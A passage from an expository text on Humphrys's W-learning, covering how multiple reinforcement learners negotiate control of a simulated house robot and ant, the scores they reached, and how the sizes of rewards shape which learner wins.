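Losses also measure a learner's stake in a decision better than its own Q-values can. For a learner that keeps the robot away from a stationary hazard, moving toward the hazard is terrible and every other direction is fine. If we measured its stake as the gap between its best and worst actions, it would compete strongly whenever the hazard was near. But its loss is close to zero unless the leader proposes moving toward the hazard, so it interferes with the other learners only then.

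The starting leader can affect the result. In another of Humphrys's examples, learner 1 loses 3 if learner 2 leads, learner 2 loses 9 if learner 3 leads, and there are no other losses. If learner 2 leads first, learner 1 overtakes it and wins. If learner 3 leads first, learner 2 overtakes it with a W-value of 9, and learner 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace learner 2. The agent then takes learner 2's action and learner 1 loses 3, although learner 1's own action would have caused no losses.

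The agent chooses the starting leader at random on every step, so it may act differently each time it visits the same state. It could record the winner for each state and reuse it, but it would have to rerun the negotiations whenever the designer added or removed a learner.

### Why negotiation can miss the smallest worst loss

In the three-learner example, negotiation ends at action b, where the worst loss is 4, even though the worst loss under c is only 1. Choosing b instead of c gains 1 for B but loses 3 for A and 1 for C.

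The reason is that C has little to lose. It loses 0.5 under a and 1 under b, while A or B loses more in each case. C therefore never takes the lead from another learner, and if it leads first, another learner replaces it immediately. Negotiation gives control to the learner with the largest loss, but the best action for the group may be one proposed by a learner with very little to lose.

In *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, a chapter of his thesis, Humphrys acknowledges that the procedure can stop at a local optimum. Switching from the winner's action back to the previous leader's would not reduce the worst loss, but some other action might. Earlier changes of leader can even increase the worst loss. When the example starts with C and then goes to B, to A and back to B, the worst loss goes from 1 to 4, then to 5, and back to 4. He compares the process to a town hall meeting where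 everyone agrees except one person. Giving in to that person annoys somebody else even more, and the chain of objections could lead anywhere.

One of several repairs Humphrys considers is to start with the action that has the highest total Q-value, which is c in the example. This achieves little by itself, because the first leader has a W-value of 0 and almost any loss displaces it.

He then adds a one-move lookahead test, under which a learner may take over only if its present loss is greater than any loss its own action would cause. Starting from c, A and B each lose 1, but A's action would make B lose 5, and B's action would make A lose 4. Neither can take over, so the agent carries out c. With this test, every change of leader reduces the worst loss, and a negotiation takes at most two rounds. The agent can still miss a better action if the learner that proposes it would lose little without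 it.

Dropping the negotiation and using the formula directly fixes the problem completely. Humphrys calls this "pure" Minimize the Worst Unhappiness. The agent calculates the worst loss any learner would suffer from each action, then picks the action for which that loss is smallest. With eight learners and nine actions, it needs only 72 Q-values, which it already has. Humphrys concludes that negotiation has no advantage over this method when learners share the same actions, although he still finds negotiation more plausible as a model of a decentralised mind.

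If there are too many actions to check, or if the actions are continuous, the agent can apply the same formula to the proposed actions only:

min_k max_i [Q_i(x,a_i) − Q_i(x,a_k)]

Here k runs over the learners. This version can't choose a compromise that no learner proposed, but it compares all the proposed actions, so it always chooses the best of them. In the example it picks c, because learner C proposes it.

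When learners have different sets of actions, the agent can't look up these losses and has to discover them by trying the actions. For this case Humphrys suggests choosing the leader partly at random and gradually reducing the randomness, to make the competition less likely to settle too early. This should help when the result depends on which learner leads first. It would probably not help C, which never loses more than 1, while A and B each lose 1 whenever C leads.

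Humphrys expected the pure rule to work even better than negotiation, but he never tested it. His results for Negotiated W-learning are therefore not direct evidence about a rule that truly minimises the worst loss.

### Whether to protect the learner with most at stake

The case for protecting a single learner is strongest when that learner is about to lose a chance that will not return. In an example from Humphrys, one of seven learners has expected values of 10 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Each of the other six has expected values of 3 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The totals are 28 and 30, so the summed-values rule picks action 2 and the first learner gets nothing.

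The first learner's Q-value of 0 for action 2 implies that this action permanently ends the chance. If the agent could take action 2 and return to the same state two steps later, the Q-value would be γ² × 10, or 3.6 when γ = 0.6. Minimising the worst unhappiness picks action 1, because its worst loss is 2, compared with 10 for action 2. The designer could get the same result from the summed-values rule by increasing the first learner's rewards, but that would also give this learner more influence in states where it doesn't face such a loss.

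Humphrys also suggests that abandoning this learner may reduce the agent's total reward in the long run, since the learner can no longer contribute to it. That doesn't follow if the Q-values are accurate, because they already include each learner's discounted future rewards. An agent meant to maximise the total of those rewards should choose 30 over 28.

There are better reasons to protect the learner. The designer may want to make sure that no objective fails completely, even if that lowers the total. Heavy discounting may also hide damage many steps ahead. If the learners used Q-learning, both totals, 28 and 30, may be wrong, because Q-learning falsely assumes that each learner will control the agent's future actions.

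The drawback of protection is that one learner can overrule any number of others. In another of Humphrys's examples, four learners each expect 1 from their own preferred action. Learners 1 and 2 also expect 0.99 from learner 4's action, and every other Q-value is 0. Learner 4's action has the highest total, 2.98 compared with 1 for each of the others, and only learner 3 loses more than 0.01 by it.

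If learner 4 leads first, however, learner 3 loses 1 and takes the lead. The other three learners now lose 1 each, but none of these losses is greater than learner 3's, so learner 3 wins and the other three get nothing. The pure rule does not determine which action to take either, because the worst loss is 1 whichever action the agent takes.

Minimising the worst unhappiness can lead to a much larger total loss than necessary, because the choice depends only on the size of the largest individual loss, not on how many learners suffer it. Suppose that one action causes a loss of 1.01 for a single learner, and the only alternative causes a loss of 1 for each of a hundred learners. The rule picks the alternative, for a total loss of 100 instead of 1.01.

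Humphrys replies that such cases should be rare. Different learners are likely to face crises in different states, so when one has a lot to lose, the others will usually have little to lose. Whether this is true depends on the objectives. A low battery, for example, could threaten all of a robot's jobs at once. The house robot could not test this well, because a learner that missed a chance could almost always recover within a few steps.

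Ignoring the number of learners has an advantage when a designer replaces one learner with three identical copies. The summed-values rule then gives that objective three times as much weight, while the copies change nothing under a rule based on the worst loss. The summed-values rule does not always favor what most learners prefer, either. With ten learners, it ranks an action that gives 100 to one and nothing to the rest as equal to an action that gives 10 to each.

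### What speaks for each rule

The largest-value rule is the simplest. Each learner supplies only its preferred action and one number, so the learners don't need to share actions or evaluate one another's proposals. The rule suits worlds in which detours rarely matter. Humphrys thinks the simulated house was one of these, which would explain why the rule came second in his tests. Two actions with similar values for one learner were usually moves in similar directions, so they tended to have similar values for the other learners too. In the example with the fire and the dirt, the dirt learner's 0 would have been more like 0.8, and it would have lost very little if the agent had gone straight ahead.

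The summed-values rule is the natural choice when the designer wants the highest total reward. Humphrys objected that a sum of Q-values is meaningless because each learner's predictions assume a different future policy, but Sarsa-style updates remove that problem. Simpkins and Isbell found that agents using sums perform worse when the learners' rewards are not on comparable scales. Reward scales also matter for the other rules.

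Minimising the worst unhappiness is better suited to objectives the designer won't trade away for a slightly higher total, particularly when a missed chance can't be recovered. If the learners share the same actions, the pure formula is the safer way to apply this rule, because it never leaves out an action like c.

Negotiated W-learning scored highest in the simulated house of the rules that Humphrys tried. It also takes little computing when there are many possible actions, because it only considers the ones that learners propose. The strongest reason to let learners overtake one another, though, is that the idea also works when they have different sets of actions. If a learner has never evaluated an action, the agent can't look up that learner's loss, but it can carry out the action and let the learner measure the loss.

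## How W-learning learns the loss, and how it did in its first test

Suppose the household robot has a water spray that only the fire learner can propose using. The dirt learner's table covers only the nine moves, so the agent can find out the dirt learner's loss only by spraying and then observing that learner's reward and the robot's next state. The original form of W-learning estimates losses from observations like these.

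The designer could instead add the spray to the dirt learner's Q-table, but every new action would then need an extra entry in every state, for every learner that lacked it. The dirt learner also may not observe smoke, in which case the robot will sometimes spray and sometimes move in what that learner treats as the same state, so there is no single new action to add. A W-value avoids both problems because it is one number per state, the learner's average loss there, whatever the leader does. If a new leader takes over the state, the same number starts to track the loss that leader causes.

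### The update

After each step, the agent updates the W-value of every learner i except the leader:

W_i(x) := (1 − α) W_i(x) + α [ Q_i(x,a_i) − ( r_i + γ max_b Q_i(y,b) ) ]

The first term in the square bracket is learner i's estimate of the value of its own preferred action. The inner brackets contain the reward it received after the leader's action plus the discounted value of the new state. The difference is one sample of the loss.

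Suppose the robot is one move away from some dirt and the dirt learner's Q-value for that move is 1. The agent follows another learner, the dirt learner receives no reward, and its best Q-value in the new state is 0.6. With γ = 0.6, the sample is 1 − (0 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64. To calculate this, the dirt learner needs only the old state, its Q-value for the move, its reward, the new state and the fact that the agent followed another learner. It doesn't need information about which action the robot took or which learner proposed it. Humphrys also considered withholding whether the agent had followed the dirt learner, but found no satisfactory way to do so, because the leader needs different treatment.

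In Q-learning, the average difference between the prediction and the outcome shrinks to zero as the prediction improves. In W-learning, Q_i(x,a_i) predicts what follows from learner i's preferred action, but the outcome follows from the leader's action. So even with perfect Q-values, the bracket averages out at the true loss, which is normally positive. As W_i(x) learns this loss, the average gap between the bracket and W_i(x) shrinks to zero.

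Each sample measures the loss from giving up control for a single step, because max_b Q_i(y,b) is the value of the new state y if learner i chooses every action from then on. If the learner can still get a reward of 1, a one-step delay reduces that reward's discounted value by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If other learners keep control for five steps, the reduction is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92, but the W-value in the first state is still only 0.4. The W-value therefore understates the loss of a learner that others overrule many times in a row.

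### The two-action case

The earlier example of the fire learner and the detour uses numbers from a two-action case in Humphrys's work. Call the fire learner 1 and the dirt learner 2:

| Learner | Straight ahead | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fire) | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 (dirt) | 0 | 0.9 |

Learner 1 prefers to go straight ahead and learner 2 prefers the detour. Suppose each action always has the same result, so every sample equals the exact loss. Let α = 0.5, with the W-values starting at W_1 = 0 and W_2 = −0.1.

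Learner 1 has the higher W-value, so on the first visit the robot goes straight ahead. Learner 2 loses 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and its W-value becomes 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.40. This is higher than 0, so learner 2 leads on the next visit and the robot takes the detour. Learner 1 now loses 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 each time:

| Visit | Leader | Action | W_1 afterwards | W_2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | straight ahead | 0 | 0.40 |
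| 2 | 2 | detour | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | detour | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | detour | 0.0875 | 0.40 |

W_1 approaches 0.1 but can never exceed it, so learner 2 keeps the lead permanently. The two learners' values for the detour add up to 1.9, compared with 1.1 for going straight ahead.

W_2 has stopped at 0.40, although learner 2's true loss is 0.9, because the agent no longer updates it. A learner with a smaller loss can therefore take the lead. Suppose a third learner now has a W-value of 0 and loses 0.5 whenever the robot takes the detour. Its W-value rises to 0.25, 0.375 and then 0.4375, and it takes the lead. If learner 2 loses the full 0.9 under the third learner's action, W_2 rises from 0.40 to 0.65 on the next visit and learner 2 takes the lead back. The third learner can't reach 0.65, so learner 2, which has more to lose, keeps the lead.

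Humphrys avoided most of this in his experiments with tables by setting α to 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. With α = 1, the first sample replaces the starting value, so W_2 would have jumped to 0.9. After that, each W-value is the plain average of all the samples so far.

### Why the leader's value stays fixed

The leader keeps its W-value while everyone else's changes. Its expected loss is zero because the agent is carrying out its preferred action, so updating it in the same way would pull its W-value down to zero and let another learner overtake it.

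In the two-action case, this would produce an endless cycle of three detours followed by one straight run. Learner 2 takes the lead with a W-value of 0.40. Over the next three detours its W-value falls to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, while learner 1's rises to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875. Learner 1 then leads for one visit, the robot goes straight ahead, and learner 2's W-value jumps to 0.475, putting it back in the lead.

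Adding up the losses instead of averaging them doesn't work either. The leader would add zero and keep its value, but the value of every other learner with any loss would rise without limit. Learner 1 loses only 0.1 per detour, but after enough detours its total would overtake learner 2's. Humphrys concludes that the leader needs its own rule, which keeps its value fixed while the others may or may not catch up.

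With this rule, each new leader must have a higher W-value than the one it replaced. The rewards have upper and lower limits, so the losses do too, and the leading W-value cannot rise forever. If n learners knew their expected losses exactly, the lead could change at most n times, as in negotiation.

When outcomes vary by chance, the W-values fluctuate at first, but each average approaches the expected loss under the current leader. If we write E[d_ki(x)] for the expected loss that leader k causes learner i in state x, the competition in that state is over once

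W_k(x) > E[d_ki(x)] for every other learner i

and the averages have settled. Learner k then holds the state because it has measured a bigger loss in the past than it now causes anyone else. There is a separate competition in every state, and each ends in its own time. The agent's final behaviour is a map of the states with a leader for each.

The argument relies on the Q-values having already settled and on the leader's action in x producing rewards and new states with fixed probabilities. Convergence can also be slow after a late change of leader. Suppose a learner has averaged 100 samples of zero when a new leader starts to cause it a loss of 1 on every visit. With α shrinking as 1/n, its W-value takes another 100 visits to reach 0.5. Humphrys expected most competitions to come down to one or two learners quickly, and the short negotiations in the house robot suggest that they did there.

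### Unlucky samples

The leader's value never changes, so any error in it stays, including one caused by a starting value that is too high. If W_1 had started at 1 in the two-action case, W_2 could have risen only to 0.9, and the robot would have gone straight ahead forever. Humphrys therefore starts all W-values at zero or at random negative numbers, which almost any real loss will exceed.

Chance in the samples is a harder problem. Suppose one learner loses nothing on 19 visits out of 20 and loses 2 on the other, an average of 0.1. A second learner loses 1 on every visit when the agent doesn't follow it. If the first learner's first sample happens to be the rare loss of 2, its W-value becomes 2 and it takes the lead. The second learner's W-value can reach only 1, so it never catches up, although its expected loss is ten times as large. Low starting values don't help, because the first sample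 has already replaced them.

Humphrys's cure is to choose the leader partly at random while the W-values are still unreliable. Learner k leads with probability

p(k) = e^(W_k(x)/T) / Σ_i e^(W_i(x)/T)

where T is a "temperature" that controls the randomness. With two learners whose W-values are 0.4 and 0.1, the first leads 57 per cent of the time if T = 1, and 95 per cent of the time if T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the learner with the highest W-value almost always leads.

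The unlucky learner would now lose the lead on many visits while T was high. It would collect more samples on those visits, so its average would fall from 2 towards 0.1. By the time the randomness faded, the learner with the steady loss of 1 would probably be ahead. The starting values don't matter under this scheme, because every learner gets samples to replace them, but the agent often follows the wrong learner during training.

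### Learners that observe only part of the state

The fire learner needs only its two readings, of smoke and walls, to learn good Q-values. But its losses also depend on what the leader does, and the leader may be responding to dirt or people. In a state that looks the same to the fire learner, the leader may take the robot towards the fire on one visit and away from it on the next.

If the fire learner has only one W-value for all these situations, that value becomes a weighted average:

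W_i(x) → Σ_j p_j E[d_j]

Here j runs over the situations that look like x to learner i, p_j is the share of its samples that come from situation j, and E[d_j] is its expected loss there.

Suppose there is smoke to the east, and the dirt is to the east on half of the visits and to the west on the rest. When the agent follows the dirt learner, the fire learner loses nothing if the dirt is to the east and 0.6 if it is to the west, so its W-value settles at the average, 0.3. If the dirt learner's W-value is 0.4 in both situations, the dirt learner always leads, even when the dirt is to the west and the fire learner has more to lose. With a separate W-value for each situation, the fire learner's would be 0.6 when the dirt was to the west, and it would lead there.

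Humphrys calls competition on partial states crude, but it needs very little memory. It also lets a designer add a new sensor, and a learner that uses it, without changing the other learners' tables. The other learners' W-values adjust to the new competitor.

Partial states can also produce negative losses, where a learner does better when the agent ignores it. This happened in Ant World, the simulation used for W-learning's first test, before the house robot. An ant has to find food and carry it back to its nest while avoiding predators. It can carry only one piece of food at a time and can drop it only at the nest. The food learner gets a reward for picking up food and observes only the direction of the food and whether the ant is carrying any. The nest learner gets a reward for arriving at the nest and observes only the direction of the nest.

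Once the ant has food, the food learner can't get any more reward until the ant has been to the nest, and it has no information about where the nest is. It therefore does better when the ant takes the nest learner's proposed action instead of its own. In the best food-gathering ant that Humphrys found, all the food learner's W-values were below zero in the states where the ant was carrying food. In the other states that the ant visited, they ranged from 0.084 to 0.195, while the nest learner's highest W-value was 0.083.

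The two learners therefore took turns. The food learner led until the ant picked up food, the nest learner led until the ant reached the nest, and then the food learner took over again. The ant brought food home although neither learner was rewarded for doing so. Together the two learners had 29 states, while a single learner with the same readings would have had 180. In this simpler world, W-learning did about as well as hand-written programs.

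Humphrys also found, unexpectedly, that the nest learner's W-values were higher when the nest lay on a diagonal. This happened because of how he had coded directions. A diagonal reading meant that the nest was exactly on the diagonal, while the other four readings covered everything in between. The ant could follow a diagonal straight home but might have to change course on any other heading, so the nest learner lost more from a delay when the nest was on a diagonal. Humphrys removed this bias for the house robot.

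### The house robot experiment

The doors and inner walls of the simulated house are in new places on every run. The robot detects things only within a small radius and can't see through walls, although it can detect smoke behind them. It senses the direction of things but not their distance, and it has no memory, so it can respond only to its current readings. It puts out a fire by moving onto the burning square.

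Besides the points for fires, dirt, people and the plug described earlier, the overall score drops by 0.1 for every step on which there is a fire anywhere in the house, and by another 0.5 if the fire is large. A fire in a distant room therefore lowers the score even when the robot can't detect it. A learner trained directly on this score receives penalties that it can't connect to anything in its readings.

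Humphrys gave the single Q-learner nine small neural networks, one for each action, with 57 on-or-off inputs and ten hidden units each. It trained for 100 rounds, and in each round it took 1,400 steps and then replayed the recorded experience 30 times. He varied the amount of replay and the design of the networks, and tested the most successful version over 20,000 steps in 30 different random houses.

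The hand-written program was the best of several that he tried. If it detected smoke, it headed towards it, with some random variation if a wall was in the way. Otherwise it moved towards any person in sight, or away from them if they were family. If nobody was in sight and the bag was full, it looked for the plug. If the bag wasn't full, it went for any dirt in view, or wandered if there was none.

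The other five systems had separate learners. Hierarchical Q-learning adds a controller that learns from the overall score which learner to follow in each state, while the remaining four use arbitration rules that need no such controller. These are the best scores that Humphrys reports for each system, with the number of values that each would store in tables:

| System | Points per 100 steps | Stored values |
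|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 | 10,800,000 |
| Hand-written program | 8.612 | none |
| W-learning on partial states | 13.446 | 1,600 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.641 | 9,601,440 |
| W-learning on full states | 14.871 | 9,601,440 |
| Largest-value rule | 15.313 | 1,440 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 | 1,440 |

All the systems with an arbitration rule start from the same 1,440 Q-values. W-learning on partial states adds one W-value for each of the learners' 160 states, for a total of 1,600 values. W-learning on full states instead adds 9.6 million W-values, one for each of eight learners in each of 1.2 million states. At four bytes per value, the partial version takes about 6 kilobytes and the full version about 38 megabytes.

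The figures in the millions are for tables that Humphrys never built, because he used neural networks for those systems. The figure for hierarchical Q-learning assumes eight learners, but he tested it with only five to keep the controller's task small. Five learners would have needed about 6 million values.

### How the learners shared control

In the best robot with partial states, the learner that watches strangers had the highest W-value, at 0.499. The dirt learner's W-values went up to 0.177. The fire learner's went up to 0.078 with a clear path to the fire, but only 0.017 with a wall in the way. Visible dirt therefore outranked a visible fire in most directions, although putting out a fire earns five times as many points. The hand-written program's strict order put fire above dirt.

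Some learners hardly needed to compete. The plug learner had almost no influence, but the learner that seeks open space took the robot past the plug often enough anyway. The learner that identifies people had negative W-values for unidentified people in seven of the eight directions. The stranger learner also approached them, since they might be strangers, and so it did the identification learner's job. In the eighth direction the roles were reversed, and the identification learner had a W-value of 0.240 while the stranger learner had −0.108. Humphrys gives no reason for the exception.

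### What the scores can support

Tuning gave all four systems with an arbitration rule a large advantage. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful candidates, searched for the reward sizes that gave each system the highest overall score. So although each candidate robot organised itself without the overall score, the search that set its reward sizes did use that score.

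Hierarchical Q-learning didn't go through this search. Its learners all had rewards of 1, which probably did little harm, since changing the size of a single reward doesn't change which action a learner prefers. But it lacked three of the learners that the other systems had, including the one that seeks open space. In the best robot with partial states, that learner and the dirt learner kept the robot moving around the house. It would therefore be risky to rank hierarchical Q-learning and W-learning by the 0.195-point gap between them on partial states.

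Reporting the best result from a search also tends to overstate how good a system is, because the winner among many candidates tested in random houses probably had some luck as well as good rewards. Differences of a point or so may not mean much. The hand-written program scored nearly 5 points below even the weakest system with separate learners. Luck is a less likely explanation for a gap that large, although a better programmer might have narrowed it. Humphrys did not know the best possible score, so it is unclear how far even 18.212 could be improved.

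The fairest comparison is between negotiated W-learning and the largest-value rule. Both use the same eight learners with the same 1,440 stored values, both respond to the robot's full set of readings at each step, and both went through a search for reward sizes. The only real difference is that negotiated W-learning compares losses, while the largest-value rule compares Q-values. Negotiated W-learning scored 19 per cent higher, which is decent evidence for comparing losses, though it comes from only one world.

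The evidence for learning the losses from experience is much weaker. The two systems that did so, one using partial states and the other full states, both scored below the largest-value rule. All the learners in the house shared the same nine moves, so they did not need to learn their losses. Negotiation looked the losses up instead and did far better. The experiment did not test W-learning in the situation that justifies it, where learners have different sets of actions.

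The largest-value rule would also work when learners have different actions, so a designer in that situation can choose between it and learned W-values. In the house robot test, the largest-value rule did better. Humphrys's defence, as mentioned earlier, is that the house offered few worthwhile detours. If the dirt learner's 0 in the two-action case were 0.8, both actions would total 1.9 and the detour would gain nothing. He proposed testing the rules in a world where detours gain more. In the 1996 paper, he called the choice between losses and plain Q-values "perhaps still an open question".

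The full-state result is also limited as evidence about W-learning, because the test used a rougher rule than the one Humphrys had designed. A neural network can't hold the leader's W-value fixed, since training it on one state also changes its output for others. Humphrys instead ran the robot for 30,000 steps with leaders chosen at random, recorded every learner's losses, and trained the networks on these records ten times. Each W-value then estimated the average loss under all the other learners' actions, including those that would never have won. He admits that this average has no clear meaning, and he expected gradually reducing the randomness to work better. The full-state score of 14.871 points was still higher than the 13.446 for partial states, which fits the idea that telling situations apart helps.

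The 1996 paper did not test the collective rules, and Humphrys's thesis lists five versions of them, all marked as not tested. He predicts that an agent using these rules would dither or neglect a learner in trouble, but the house robot provides no evidence for or against this.

One of the untested versions, Collective W-learning, is meant for learners with different sets of actions. It reverses the W-learning update by changing only the leader's W-value, which estimates the total loss that following this learner causes all the others. The agent follows the learner with the lowest value. In ordinary W-learning, a learner's W-value can settle without that learner ever leading. Here, a learner has to lead in a state before the agent can measure the harm it does there, so if its starting value is too high, it might never lead in that state. To prevent this, Humphrys starts the values at zero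 or below, or again chooses the leader partly at random. He also expected the method to be almost useless when learners observe only part of the state. If the plug learner observes only the plug, its W-value would average the harm of heading for the plug over every arrangement of fires, dirt and people in the house.

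## How the size of each reward shapes behaviour

In a W-learning agent, each learner's influence depends on how large its losses can be, not on a list of priorities. The designer controls this through the sizes of the rewards. Some changes to the rewards alter only how often a learner wins, while others change the action it prefers or remove an action from the agent's behaviour.

### Multiplying the rewards

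The simplest learners have rewards with only two values. They receive r whenever a certain good event happens and a smaller amount s on every other step. Let G(x,a) be the discounted number of good events that such a learner can expect after action a if its own best actions follow. In a task without end, the learner collects s on every step and an extra r − s at each good event, so

Q(x,a) = s/(1 − γ) + (r − s) G(x,a)

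The first term is the same for every action, so the ranking of the actions depends only on G. The sizes of r and s have no effect on G, and the preferred action therefore stays the same for any r greater than s. The loss from taking action a instead of the preferred action a_i is

Q(x,a_i) − Q(x,a) = (r − s) [ G(x,a_i) − G(x,a) ]

Multiplying both rewards by c multiplies r − s by c, so every loss is also multiplied by c. In the earlier example, a dirt learner one move away from some dirt had a loss of 1 − (0 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64. If the reward for dirt is 3 instead of 1, the loss becomes 3 − (0 + 0.6 × 1.8) = 1.92.

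Humphrys derives the same proportionality in *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)* and compares two versions of a learner that avoids predators. One receives −10 when a predator is visible and the other receives −0.1. Both propose the same actions, but the first is far more likely to win. He also considers an extreme case, a house robot whose wall-following learner has a reward of 1 while all the others have 0.001. The wall learner would win almost everywhere, and the robot would stand still next to a wall because that learner is rewarded for keeping a wall in the same direction.

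Only the ratios between learners matter. Doubling every learner's rewards doubles every loss and leaves every winner in place.

This proportionality also saves a lot of training. The house robot's learners took 300,000 steps of random exploration to learn their Q-values with rewards of 1. To test a different reward size, Humphrys multiplied a learner's whole Q-table by the new size.

He could not do the same with the W-values, because a W-value depends on which learner is leading. Suppose learner 2 leads in some state with a W-value of 0.5, and learner 1 loses 0.3 there. Doubling learner 1's rewards raises its loss to 0.6, so it takes the lead. Learner 3 loses 0.9 under learner 1's action, so it takes over and keeps the lead. If learner 1 would have lost 0.1 under learner 3's action before the doubling, it now loses 0.2. Learner 1's W-value has therefore fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, although its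 rewards have doubled. After any change in reward size, the agent has to rerun the whole competition.

With three or more reward values, changing just one of them can change the preferred action. Suppose a learner receives 1 for its best event, 0.1 for a good event and 0 otherwise. Action a leads to the best event on the fifth step and nothing before. Action b leads to a good event on each of the first four steps and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.6, a is worth 0.6⁴ × 1 = 0.13 and b is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = 0.22, so the learner prefers b. If the designer raises the reward for the best event to 2, a is worth 0.26 and the learner prefers it.

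A designer who meant only to make this learner stronger has also changed which actions it proposes. It may now propose the same action as the leader, which reduces its loss to zero. Humphrys points out in *3-reward (or more) reward functions* that the safe way to strengthen such a learner is to multiply all its rewards by the same positive number, which keeps its preferred actions and scales its losses.

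### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the designer adds k to a learner's reward on every step. In a task without end, every Q-value rises by

k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ)

This amount is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the losses. It also cancels out of the samples W-learning uses to estimate them, because the prediction rises by k/(1 − γ) and the outcome rises by k + γk/(1 − γ), which is equal. W-learning therefore treats a learner with rewards of 1.5 and 1.1 exactly like one with rewards of 0.4 and 0. The summed-values rule is also unaffected, because every action's total rises equally.

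Adding a constant to a learner's rewards can change which learner the largest-value rule chooses. The house robot's family learner could get a reward of 0.67 for each step when the robot is out of the family's way and 0 otherwise, or it could get 0 when the robot is out of the way and −0.67 when it is not. The two versions differ by a constant, so W-learning gives the same results with either. With γ = 0.6, the first version's Q-values are about 1.7 higher, and under the largest-value rule it would control the robot in an empty room, as in the earlier example. The second version's Q-values are never above zero, so any learner with a positive Q-value would overrule it, even when that meant driving into someone.

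In tasks that end, adding a constant k to every reward can change the agent's behaviour. If n steps remain, the constant adds k(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return. This still cancels when every episode has a fixed length, because n is the same whatever the agent does, but not when some actions end the episode sooner than others.

Suppose a learner with discount factor γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 for docking at the charger, which ends the episode. Docking now is worth 1 and docking one step later is worth 0.9, so the learner prefers to dock now. If the designer adds 0.2 to every reward, docking now is worth 1.2 but never docking is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the learner prefers never to dock.

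A negative constant has the opposite effect. Suppose another learner in this task receives 1 for dirt that takes five moves to reach, and nothing for docking. Fetching the dirt is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If the designer subtracts 0.3 from every reward, fetching the dirt is worth about −0.57 and docking immediately is worth −0.3, so the learner now prefers to end the episode and leave the dirt. Designers often use a small penalty on each step to encourage speed. In a task without end, the penalty leaves the losses unchanged only if it applies to every step. The food learner in Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit world receives a penalty of 0.1 only on steps without a meal, which widens the gap between its two rewards from 1 to 1.1 and makes its losses 10 per cent larger.

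### When an action disappears

Increasing a reward gradually doesn't change behaviour gradually. Suppose a robot can take a short cut across a wet floor. Its work learner prefers the short cut, and in three different situations it loses 2, 5 or 8 if the robot goes the long way round. Its safety learner prefers the long way and loses w if the robot takes the short cut. The learner with the larger loss wins:

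| Safety loss w | Work would lose 2 | Work would lose 5 | Work would lose 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short cut | short cut | short cut |
| 4 | long way | short cut | short cut |
| 6 | long way | long way | short cut |
| 9 | long way | long way | long way |

Between w = 5 and w = 8, raising the penalty does not change the robot's behaviour. Just above 8, the robot stops taking the short cut altogether. If the third situation is rare, this change will barely affect the robot's average performance, even though the short cut was most useful in that situation.

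With only two learners and two actions, the summed-values rule gives the same table as W-learning. The results differ when more learners are affected. If a second work learner would also lose 5 in the third situation, the summed-values rule adds the two losses, so the agent keeps taking the short cut there until w reaches 13. Under W-learning, the agent still stops taking it when w reaches 8.

When harm is uncertain, w is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of a penalty of 100 gives w = 1, and raising the penalty to 1,000 gives w = 10, which is enough to remove the short cut everywhere. Teaching notes from Dublin City University recommend raising the penalty in this way for an outcome that the agent must avoid. In their example, an action gives a reward of either 100 or −100 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0. Changing the −100 to −1,000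 lowers the expected reward to −450, and the agent soon learns to avoid the action. However, the larger penalty also makes the agent give up the action in every other situation where the risk is similar and the benefit is less than the new expected penalty.

An agent won't always avoid an event if the penalty for it is too small. In *The House Robot problem*, Humphrys warns that an agent may accept a punishment now to gain a larger reward later. With w = 4, the robot still crosses the wet floor in two of the three situations.

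*A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) tested an agent with a single neural-network learner, which received a weighted sum of three penalties: one for each time step, one for accelerating backwards and one for accelerating forwards. With the three sets of weights that gave the time-step penalty zero weight, (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1) in the order above, the agent learned to choose the null action every time, which avoided both acceleration penalties. It did not do this with the other three sets tested, (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5).

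Going from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 1, 0) doubles the weight on backward acceleration, but it also removes the time penalty, which was the agent's only incentive to hurry. In the three failed cases, therefore, no time penalty offset the acceleration penalties. The experiment didn't test time weights between 0 and 0.5, so it doesn't show how low the time weight can go before the agent fails.

### Why avoidance can outlast its reason

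Suppose the floor was wet when the robot learned its values, and w was 9. The floor has since dried, so the short cut is now harmless. The safety learner's estimate can change only if the robot takes the short cut, because Q-learning updates an action's value only after the agent tries that action. The robot no longer takes the short cut, so w stays at 9 and the robot keeps taking the long way.

If the agent learns its W-values from experience, there is a second obstacle. The safety learner has the highest W-value in this state, and W-learning keeps the highest W-value fixed. The work learner's W-value can rise to 8 at most, so it never reaches the safety learner's.

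The robot would need very little new experience to correct the mistake. With α = 0.5, one safe crossing would halve the estimated loss to 4.5, and the robot would then take the short cut whenever the work learner stood to lose 5 or 8. Three safe crossings would bring the estimate down to about 1.1, below all three thresholds. If the estimate is a plain average, the robot recovers more slowly. After 100 harmful crossings with a loss of 9 each, it would need 13 safe ones to bring the average below 8.

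Random exploration occasionally provides such crossings. An agent that picks one of nine actions at random on 5 per cent of steps tries any particular action by chance about once in 180 visits to a state. Humphrys let random learners lead throughout the training of the Q-values, so that no learner would miss an action just because others kept winning. This makes the values reliable at the end of training but doesn't account for later changes. A robot also cannot safely keep testing every dangerous action, so a designer may have to run these trials in a simulator or under supervision.

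An accident on the first of very few crossings can have the same effect even if the world does not change, as with the unlucky W-values described earlier.

### The sizes that the genetic search found

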